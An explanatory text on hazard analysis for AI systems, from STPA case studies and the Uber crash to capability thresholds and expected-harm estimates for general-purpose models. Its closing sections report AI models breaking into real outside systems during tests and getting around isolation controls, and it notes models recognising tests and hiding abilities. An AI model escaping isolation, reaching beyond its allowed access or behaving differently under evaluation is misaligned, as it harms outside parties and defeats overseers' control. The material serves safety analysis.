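| Performance-related | Time, the physician's reputation | Efficiency, money | Efficiency, quality, reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Patient privacy | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy | Creativity, diversity, accessibility |

Under Guide 51's narrow definition of harm, the storyboard tool would have hardly any hazards, because nobody is injured when an artist cannot get a usable picture.

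### A sepsis warning for preterm infants

Late-onset sepsis begins after an infant's first week of life. It resembles other conditions, and by the time a blood test confirms it, the disease is often well advanced. Doctors therefore give antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but the antibiotics have side effects. The developers want the model to raise an alarm before a doctor suspects anything.

Rismani and colleagues drew separate system boundaries around the data, the model's development and its use on the ward. Each boundary has its own hazards, whose wording is slightly shortened here.

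| Boundary | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | The training dataset breaks privacy rules; is unbalanced across labels; is mislabelled; contains features that exist because physicians suspected sepsis; is too small |
| Model development and evaluation | The model does not meet performance requirements; is not interpretable; the developers do not properly evaluate its performance; its interpretability; its privacy and fairness |
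| Clinical use | The physician misunderstands the model's output; wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics; diagnoses sepsis too late |

Features that exist because a physician suspected sepsis are especially dangerous because they make the model look better than it is. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order extra tests, and a record of those tests strongly predicts a diagnosis. Suppose that in old records the model flags 80 of 100 infants who had sepsis, but in 60 of those cases it relies on a test that a doctor had already ordered. Its measured sensitivity of 80% would pass a hospital threshold of 75%, yet it would have given an early warning in only 20 cases.

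Rismani and colleagues leave writing safety requirements to a later stage, but reversing an unsafe control action gives a first version of one. For example, one unsafe control action in the data boundary occurs when the team processing the data selects unsuitable clinical variables as features. Reversing it gives the requirement that the team must exclude any variable recorded because a physician already suspected sepsis. The hospital could check the result by measuring how many infants the model flags before any doctor suspects the disease.

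The analysis covers three relationships on the ward: the warning system alerts the physician, the physician orders a blood test from the laboratory, and the physician diagnoses and treats the infant. One of the 12 unsafe control actions is a physician's failure to order a needed test, which can result from relying too heavily on the algorithm. A physician might notice that an infant is unusually limp but wait because there has been no alarm. The resulting requirement is that physicians order a blood test whenever an infant's condition calls for one, even if the system has not raised an alarm. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because even a very good model misses some cases, and the danger comes from how the physician acts when it does.

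The hospital's rules also affect whether the software controls the doctors. If doctors may ignore the software, its alarm is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the software in effect controls them, and a false alarm leads directly to a needless test. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew two control diagrams for the same software.

Some of the hazards fit STPA's definition poorly. "Does not meet performance requirements" describes a deviation from a specification. Leveson and Thomas warn against wording hazards this way, and the model that relies on doctors' suspicions could still meet the requirements. A late diagnosis is a control action with the wrong timing, so listing it as a hazard makes the next step nearly circular. A better hazard would be "an infant with sepsis goes untreated while treatment could still help", which also covers a slow laboratory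 or a message that never reaches the doctor.

The uneven wording may come from using two definitions. The paper describes hazards as conditions that "could be a potential source of harm", while its accompanying guideline repeats STPA's stricter definition. The links between hazards and losses also reflect the analysts' judgement. They linked an unbalanced dataset, but not one that is too small, to an infant's death, although a model trained on too few cases could also miss sepsis. To keep the diagram simple, they left out nurses and parents, who may be the first to notice that an infant is ill.

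### Insulin doses and storyboards

Clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and include too few people from minorities, so doses that suit the participants may not suit everyone else. An insulin controller that learns from each patient's glucose readings could adjust the dose to suit that patient.

In operation, the hazards are that the artificial pancreas gives a larger or smaller dose than the patient needs at a given time. In the model's design, the hazards are the same two errors in simulation. In patient care, they are that the physician misdiagnoses the patient's condition or cannot monitor it.

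The operating hazards describe the whole device and allow for many causes, such as a faulty glucose sensor, a damaged pump valve, or developers rewarding the controller for the wrong thing. They therefore satisfy Leveson and Thomas's tests better than most of the sepsis hazards do. One unsafe control action is setting too large a dose, which can lower blood sugar dangerously. Reversing this gives the requirement that the controller must never set a larger dose than the patient needs at that time. Engineers cannot test this requirement until someone defines "needs" with a number, such as the lowest glucose level the patient's doctor will accept.

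The diagram also shows no direct feedback from the patient to the controller or the pump, so a patient about to go running, which lowers blood sugar, would have no way to tell the controller about the run.

Rismani and colleagues found no unsafe control actions directly related to social or ethical risks within the operating boundary. When they examined the model's design, they saw that a narrow set of simulated patients could lead to ineffective doses for groups missing from that set. An analyst who examined only the working device could easily have concluded that the risks were purely technical.

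For storyboards, the analysts examined the training data, the image model together with its safety filters, and the filmmaker's use of the tool.

| Boundary | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Training data | The dataset lacks good-quality pairs of text and images; contains harmful content; lacks diversity |
| Combination of models | The system creates an image that does not match the prompt; cannot generate an image; generates an unsafe image |
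| Use by the filmmaker | The artist cannot create a video; cannot create one that meets the client's requirements; the video spreads false and harmful information |

In one unsafe control action, the company's responsible-AI team tells the product team too late what the data filters must remove, so the product team uses old filters. To prevent this, the responsible-AI team must deliver its filtering rules before the product team starts processing data.

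This case grew out of an earlier comparison of methods in *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied both STPA and FMEA, a method that starts from the ways parts or steps can fail, to the same text-to-image systems. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words. Many such words come from marginalised groups, whose artists might then find the tool less useful. STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as the late filtering rules, which FMEA missed because its worksheet listed only the filtering steps. The same researcher led both analyses with the same information, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so what they learned from one may have influenced the other.

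### What PHASE adds to STPA

Rismani and colleagues drew on their experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps of STPA and adapts them to three difficulties with AI.

One difficulty is opacity, since developers cannot directly control what a model learns. Under PHASE, analysts should therefore draw boundaries around the processes of developing and using the model, where people make decisions.

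A model's capabilities are also uncertain and can change, so PHASE adds loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use makes the safeguards out of date. For example, a hospital might retrain its sepsis model to raise alarms much earlier without updating the doctors' training. The doctors might then dismiss a correct alarm because the infant looks well.

Complex output makes boundaries harder to draw. A text-to-image tool has so many possible uses that a boundary around "use of the tool" barely helps identify who could prevent a harm. Rismani and colleagues narrowed the boundary to making and sharing one storyboard, because people can control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish it.

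The guideline also recommends starting with two to six hazards and a diagram of only three or four controllers and controlled processes. Its worked example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The losses include loss of justice, and the hazards include the judge misunderstanding the prediction. In one loss scenario, the judge enters incorrect information and the software gives no feedback on the quality of that information.

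STPA already allowed much of this because it is not limited to physical losses or technical controllers. The main additions are AI-specific prompts, examples and templates for developers who have never done a hazard analysis, and the advice that a component can be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another.

The evidence that PHASE improves an analysis is weak. The people who developed the method also applied it and judged its benefits by reflecting on the experience. No second team analysed the same systems, and no comparison group used another method or no method. Nobody checked whether the hazards occurred in practice or whether removing them reduced harm. Students in a graduate course tried the guideline, and their trial helped improve its wording but did not measure how many hazards it helps people find.

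The authors acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all of AI and that an analyst's values affect the results. They suggest that several analysts compare their lists. They also note that describing every relationship as control and feedback can miss collaboration and social influence. For example, when a nurse and a doctor discuss an alarm and decide together, it is not obvious which of them is the controller.

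### Drug-risk scores and facial recognition

In an earlier study, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs and to facial recognition for police investigations, both of which have serious social effects. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert analyzed the drug score, and four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert analyzed facial recognition. The teams had no direct access to the systems that doctors and police use, so they worked from manuals, patents, official testimony and published research.

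| System | Some of the hazards | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-risk score | The doctor under-prescribes; the doctor or pharmacist turns the patient away; the patient gives up on the medical system | Untreated pain, unequal treatment, patients driven to illegal drugs |
| Facial recognition | Police obtain a warrant for the wrong person; the investigator trusts a match too much; accuracy differs between demographic groups | Wrongful convictions, lost jobs, loss of confidence in the justice system |

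Using STPA, the team compared the drug score's target with the programme's goal. The goal was to prevent addiction and overdose deaths, but the score was optimised to reduce drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. A doctor who refuses a patient may reduce diversion while pushing that patient towards more dangerous street drugs. Doctors also have a reason to refuse, because accepting many high-scoring patients can affect their own ratings. Jatho and colleagues note that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted these programmes, while overdose deaths rose. Those trends are consistent with their concern, but other changes in the drug supply could explain them.

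They also cite Kilby, who rebuilt a similar score from comparable data. Among the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were true positives, and this group contained only 37% of all the patients the score should have found. Of 100,000 patients, 1,000 would be in the top 1%. About 110 of them would need help. The other 890 would not, and they might lose access to pain relief. Another 187 or so patients who needed help would have lower scores. Missing data creates the opposite danger, because a patient at high risk of addiction looks safe if the score defaults to zero.

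For facial recognition, Jatho and colleagues identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions, mostly decisions by developers. One unsafe action is failing to define measures of success that cover social and ethical effects. Reversing it gives a requirement that developers define such measures before building the model, including how often it may wrongly match an innocent person. A claim of high accuracy does not meet this requirement, because even a very accurate system can misidentify many people. Jatho and colleagues calculate that if police searched for each of New York City's 5.4 million adults once, a system with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

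The listed item "Actual perpetrator not in database" is not a hazard in STPA's sense, because a hazard must be preventable and police cannot prevent this state. The preventable state is that investigators treat the closest match as the perpetrator when the perpetrator may not be in the database.

The study shows that STPA can accommodate social and ethical losses with little change. It is weaker evidence that the method discovers them, because the researchers already knew from earlier work that the score's target did not match the programme's goal, and they had read Kilby's results. The study is also not fully independent of PHASE, since two of PHASE's authors, Jatho and Kroll, had written a paper with Rismani and Moon on safety engineering for machine learning.

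### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no pedestrian crossing. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the main official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reanalysed the crash using that report and other public records.

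| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | The classification keeps changing, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.5 seconds | The software treats her as a stationary object and adjusts the car's path slightly |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identifies an emergency, but a built-in delay holds back its response for one second in case of a false alarm |
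| About 1 second | The operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends and an alarm sounds, but the software does not brake hard because it can no longer avoid the crash |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The hazardous state began before the software detected anyone. The car was moving at 45 mph, its software could not reliably handle a pedestrian in the road, and the operator was not watching. That combination leads to a death in the wrong surroundings. According to Macrae, the operator looked down for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving (34%). Not every glance was long enough to be dangerous, but the car was probably in the hazardous state several times that evening without harming anyone.

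A search for deviations would find some of the problems and miss others.

| Part of the system | Deviated from expected behaviour | Worked as configured |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving software | It misclassified Herzberg and did not predict her path | It discarded her movement history, delayed its response and ruled out hard braking once a crash was unavoidable |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Nothing | It stayed off while Uber's software was driving |
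| Operator | She watched a television programme on her phone | She worked alone, as Uber had arranged since October 2017 |

It is debatable whether even the misclassification was a deviation, because Uber was testing unfinished software that it expected to fail at times, and it relied on the operator to step in. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. But it also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator deviated from Uber's instructions, but safety researchers would expect many people in that job to do the same.

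A HAZOP team could have found the braking delay by applying the guide word "late" to emergency braking. It might then have listed the operator as a safeguard and ended the analysis there. In an STPA, the operator is another controller, so the analyst also has to consider what happens if the operator doesn't brake.

The length of the operator's glances away from the road is an attribute that Uber could have given a threshold. At a speed of 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop. Suppose the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and could see a pedestrian 5.6 seconds ahead, as early as the software detected Herzberg:

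longest safe glance = warning time − reaction time − braking distance / speed

This gives 5.6 − 1.5 − 29/20 ≈ 2.7 seconds. The operator's final glance lasted about five seconds. If the pedestrian had been visible only four seconds ahead, the limit would have been about 1.1 seconds. Uber already had a camera facing the operator, but the NTSB found that the company rarely used the recordings to check operators' behaviour. After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring and put a second operator back in each car.

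The one-second delay also needed a limit. With the same braking, and ignoring that the car was already slowing gently for a turn, a response at 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph and delayed the car's reaching Herzberg by roughly half a second. Police calculated that she needed 2.1 more feet to get clear, about the distance a person walks in half a second. The estimate is too rough to show that she would have lived, but it shows how much harm a delay meant to reduce false alarms could do.

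Uber's clean record on the route could not have ruled out the danger. Its cars had driven the test circuit about 50,000 times. Even if those circuits were independent, the 3/n rule shows that driving them without a death is compatible with a rate of up to 6 deaths per 100,000 circuits. At 11.2 miles a circuit, that is about one death every 187,000 miles.

Macrae coded 48 documents about the crash and grouped its causes into five domains of sociotechnical risk.

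| Domain | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts depend on one another | The braking delay turned a manageable situation into a critical one |
| Organisational | How people manage and supervise the work | Uber had no safety management system |
| Technological | What the technology can and cannot do | Reclassifying an object erased its movement history |
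| Epistemic | What people know or fail to learn | Operators often met pedestrians crossing away from crossings, but the software still handled them poorly |
| Cultural | What people value and assume | Managers reportedly focused on the number of miles driven |

The domains describe causes, so in an STPA they would help most with the loss scenarios. The epistemic example is also relevant to the choice of worst-case conditions. Uber's own operators regularly saw people cross the road as Herzberg did, so an analyst could easily have thought to include such a crossing. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from one case with contested reporting, and 23 of the 48 documents are press reports. The study also has no comparison with a similar company that had no fatal crash, so it cannot show which of these patterns distinguish a dangerous test programme from an ordinary one.

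Fixing the software would have removed only some of the danger. According to Uber, its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). But an operator watching television would still have been unable to help in other situations that the new software could not handle.

### Stating hazards for the whole system

In all four cases, a hazard worded around one technical part leaves out causes that a hazard worded around the whole system would include.

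| Case | Hazard in one part | Hazard in the whole system | A cause that the first wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | The model misses its accuracy target | An infant with sepsis goes untreated while treatment could still help | A doctor waits for an alarm |
| Insulin controller | The algorithm calculates the wrong dose | The patient receives more or less insulin than needed | A pump valve sticks |
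| Storyboards | The filter allows a harmful image | A published video spreads false or harmful information | A harmless-looking picture misleads viewers |
| Uber test car | The software misclassifies a pedestrian | The car is moving and neither the software nor the operator is able to stop it in time | The operator is looking at a phone |

The Uber case supports Dobbe's advice to draw a wide system boundary. A boundary around the software alone would have excluded how many operators were in the car and whether anyone checked that they were watching the road. Uber could control both of these, though it could not control where pedestrians crossed.

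A hazard can also be too broad. "The patient comes to harm" gives a designer as little help as the expectation "cause no harm".

As with the hospital's dosing software, the limit for one part depends on the rest of the system. How long an operator can safely look away from the road depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how far ahead a pedestrian is visible, so Uber could not have set that limit by studying the operator alone.

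## Thresholds for general-purpose AI

A dosing system recommends doses and a grid alarm detects faults, but people use the AI model behind a chatbot for many different tasks, such as writing letters, checking contracts and repairing software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Expected behaviour, system boundaries and hazards are harder to define for such models.

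Suppose someone asks a model to find the security flaws in a program. A correct answer would help the program's owner protect it, but it would also help someone who plans to attack one of its users. The output is the same in both cases, so a HAZOP team could not find the hazard by comparing outputs with a design intent.

The boundary of a general-purpose AI system also changes with the tools connected to the model. In a chat window the model can only produce text, but with a web browser and an email account it can also take actions such as sending messages. Ten optional tools allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and customers can add tools the developer has never seen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses whole AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, instead of models alone.

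Analysts normally draw the boundary around what their side can control, but the developer of a general-purpose model controls little of its deployment. Another company may build the model into a product for teenagers. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Under risk management guidance, organisations should state a system's intended use and foresee its misuse. But Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

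Many developers have instead set thresholds for what a model can do, regardless of what its users want from it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in 2025 and found such thresholds in nine.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards or other action. Developers can derive one by working backwards from a harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's framework links each outcome the company wants to prevent to a threat scenario and to the abilities that would make it possible. The example below starts with a scenario like one of Meta's and adds a test and a threshold from other organisations.

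| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Criminals use a model to take over a company's network and demand a ransom |
| Enabling ability | The model can carry out the whole intrusion without human help |
| Test | The model tries to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps |
| Threshold | OpenAI's "High" level, which includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
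| Safeguard | OpenAI does not release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk |

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced the same month, succeeded in six of ten attempts. As Anterola and colleagues point out, this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. Any precautions were at the company's discretion.

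OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a higher level, called "Critical". A model that reaches this level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, named Astra as the first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

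A capability threshold works like the hospital's trigger for calling in the supplier, not like its safety threshold. When Astra crossed the Critical level, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards, but the crossing did not by itself show that Astra was unsafe to use.

### The wording in three frameworks

Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that three developers were using in mid-2026. The table paraphrases it.

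| Area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened systems without human help, or devises new strategies itself |
| Chemical and biological weapons (lower level) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
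| AI that speeds up AI research | Progress at twice the rate expected without AI's contribution | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Because Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold by harm and OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do, a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if few attackers could access it.

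Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave a lot to the company's judgement. Anthropic's framework does not specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed its thresholds for weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that many models already gave "significant help" if its higher weapons threshold was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, since a badly worded threshold is a poor reason to restrict a model. However, a company commits itself to little if it can reinterpret a threshold after seeing the results.

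A threshold also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues warn that developers often compare a new model with earlier AI models, which can make growing danger look normal. If each model adds 20% to the harm its predecessor made possible, no single step looks alarming, but after five models the total is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times the original. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for biological weapons by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

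OpenAI's wording may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework to classify Astra.

### What an ability leaves out

Under Guide 51's definition, a dangerous ability is a hazard because it is a potential source of harm, like the gas in the chemical plant's tank, whether or not any has escaped. Under STPA's definition, it is usually not a hazard, because the system needs the ability to do its job. A model that repairs software has to be able to find flaws, just as the plant has to store chemicals. The hazardous state might instead be that someone who intends to attack a hospital has access to the model and nothing will stop them in time.

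In their paper on risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues similarly describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A capability test doesn't measure how many people can misuse the model, whether safeguards would stop them, or how much damage each successful misuse would do.

Suppose model A succeeds in 60% of attempted break-ins, but its developer gives access only to vetted customers, so criminals make only 10 attempts a year. Model B succeeds in 5%, but anyone can download it, and criminals make 10,000 attempts a year. If each success costs the victim $4 million, model A causes 10 × 0.6 × $4 million = $24 million of damage a year and model B causes 10,000 × 0.05 × $4 million = $2 billion. A capability threshold of 50% would flag only model A.

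The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test an ability before anyone has been harmed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Developers can measure an ability before such data exist, without estimating how many criminals will use the model or what they will attack. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

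The tests can also miss abilities. On the simulated company network, models got further when testers allowed them more computing, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails a test with little computing may pass with more. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability.

These weaknesses matter most when a model stays below the threshold, because staying below it is weak evidence of safety, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. Crossing the threshold is still a good reason to look at safeguards and access.

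### Thresholds in expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that every company would measure in the same way, though a company could still adopt stricter ones. For misuse, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Their method, which adapts earlier work by Murray and others, has roughly six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the ways people could misuse the model.
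2. Estimate the yearly harm in each scenario without AI.
3. Choose a test that tracks the ability each scenario depends on.
4. Use the test result to estimate how many attacks the model would add and how often they would succeed.
5. Add up the extra harm and adjust it for how widely the developer makes the model available.
6. Compare the total with a limit.

In one of their ten cyberattack scenarios, Anterola and colleagues describe criminals making 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks. Half succeed, at a cost of $4 million each, so the yearly harm is $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. Because the model completed six of ten test runs, they also assume that 60% of these extra attempts would succeed. The extra harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

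Across all ten scenarios, the extra harm is $67.9 billion a year if the developer offers the model to the public. The paper compares this with a figure of $1 billion from Californian law. To keep the extra harm below that figure, the developer would have to cut exposure to less than about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were public.

| How the developer releases the model | Extra harm per year |
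|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

The table shows why a threshold should account for release conditions, but its values are rough. Anterola and colleagues assumed the exposure levels rather than measuring them. Their starting estimate of $500 billion for worldwide cybercrime has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out the harm that AI prevents by helping defenders. The Californian figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

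A more serious problem is that the test result hardly affects the verdict. By their calculation, a model that never completed the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion a year, mainly through phishing and other simple crimes. GPT-5.5's two successes raise the total to $55.9 billion, and Mythos Preview's six raise it to $67.9 billion. All three figures are far above the $1 billion limit, so the limit cannot justify setting the threshold between no successes and one.

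Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. The threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network at all within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, and they argue that a first success is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%.

The rule is also meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, so it applies only when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is above zero. However, the lower end is above zero whenever at least one attempt succeeds, so a single run can still decide the result. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.25%. The rule can also miss a capable model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and testers would need about 60 attempts to reduce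 the chance of seeing no successes below 5%.

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how often they succeed. No available test combines coverage of the whole process, independent validation and room for better models to score higher. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, while some of the main obstacles are practical. These gaps make the ability-based thresholds in companies' frameworks hard to replace for now.

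AI that speeds up AI research has no single path to harm, so they propose a threshold based on the speed of progress. A company crosses it if its models improve at five times the earlier trend or faster for at least three months, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier:

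16 / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast and did not cross the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues took the factor of five in their common threshold from OpenAI's threshold, which they consider less demanding than Anthropic's because only a more advanced model would cross it. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, five times the trend over that period produces the same extra progress as Anthropic's doubling does over a year. The two are not equivalent over other periods. Anterola and colleagues intend the common threshold as a minimum, but a company that progressed at three times the trend for a whole year would never cross it, even though it would gain two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires.

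### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

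Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They cite an experiment by Heiding and others in which 54% of people clicked on a link in a message from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose analysts think that 20% of phishing messages come from systems like this. The chance that someone clicks on a message they receive is then:

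0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20

If a cheaper model raises the AI share to 60%, the chance of a click rises to about 0.37. But suppose email filters also improve, from stopping half of all messages to stopping 90%, and work equally well on both kinds. Clicks per 1,000 messages sent then fall from about 102 to 37. A capability threshold would register only the better model, whereas the network would show that the risk had fallen.

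Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome to its likely cause. With the original 20% share, a message that someone clicked on has a 0.108/0.204 ≈ 53% chance of having come from an AI system. Analysts can use similar reasoning to find which changes would be most likely to push the risk past a limit.

In these networks, a variable that depends on ten others, each with two values, needs a table with 1,024 rows, and there is often too little data on AI-enabled attacks to fill it. Experts' estimates can help, but experts disagree. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they do not directly represent attackers adapting to better filters and defenders responding in turn. Such a loop could matter more than any single probability, as in the hospital, where pharmacists changed their behaviour when the software improved.

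In their other paper, Jackson and colleagues compare these networks with scenario-based methods like the one Anterola and colleagues use. Scenarios describe particular attacks in more detail, while networks better show how attacks, defences and conditions of use affect one another. Neither method determines how much risk is tolerable. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus on which structure suits which risk.

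### What the law requires developers to define

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers choose which abilities to test and what results count as crossing a threshold. As Anterola and colleagues point out, the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for falling short of a common minimum. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

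Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories must estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, a term that the code does not define, according to Jackson and colleagues. They must also set criteria for accepting those risks, normally as measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. These criteria are testable, but the developer again chooses the values.

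OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices correspond to both sets of rules. Its processes cover models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. Limiting release would do little about harm that starts in a company's own tests, as it did in several incidents in 2026.

### Tests that reached real systems

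*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

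The hazardous state was that a model with instructions to attack was connected to the internet while the testers believed it was isolated. This state existed before the model did anything. A more cautious model might have noticed the evidence and stopped before affecting anyone outside, but the environment would have been just as badly configured for the next test.

It is less clear how the models deviated, because the testers had asked them to attack the systems in front of them. They deviated from a broader expectation that a model should stop when it has good reason to think its targets are real. Anthropic based its judgement on that expectation, which is reasonable, but the same behaviour would have been a good result in a test that scored only successful attacks.

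OpenAI had a similar incident with a different cause. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In Anthropic's case the connection was there by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models found a way out, and this difference affects which safety criterion would have helped.

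| Criterion | Connection left open by mistake | Models get around the controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability is below a threshold | Shows how much isolation matters, but not whether the test is isolated | The same |
| A harmless probe cannot reach the internet before the test | Would probably have revealed the connection | Could be met, because the models find the way out later |
| No traffic leaves the test network during the test | Breached at the first outside connection | Breached at the first outside connection, if the models cannot also evade the monitoring |
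| The model stops when its targets appear to be real | Limits the harm, but leaves the connection open | Limits the harm, if the model recognises the targets |

The probe takes few resources and would have been the obvious safeguard against a configuration error. Monitoring the traffic covers both cases, but only if someone or something acts on the alarm. A capability threshold would have caught neither incident, but it identifies the models for which testers most need the other checks.

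### METR's review and OpenAI's halt time

In 2026, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

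If a model's risk is low because its safeguards are effective, it may stay low as models improve. But the argument that risk is low because models have limited ability weakens with each more capable model, so a capability threshold is needed to show when it no longer holds.

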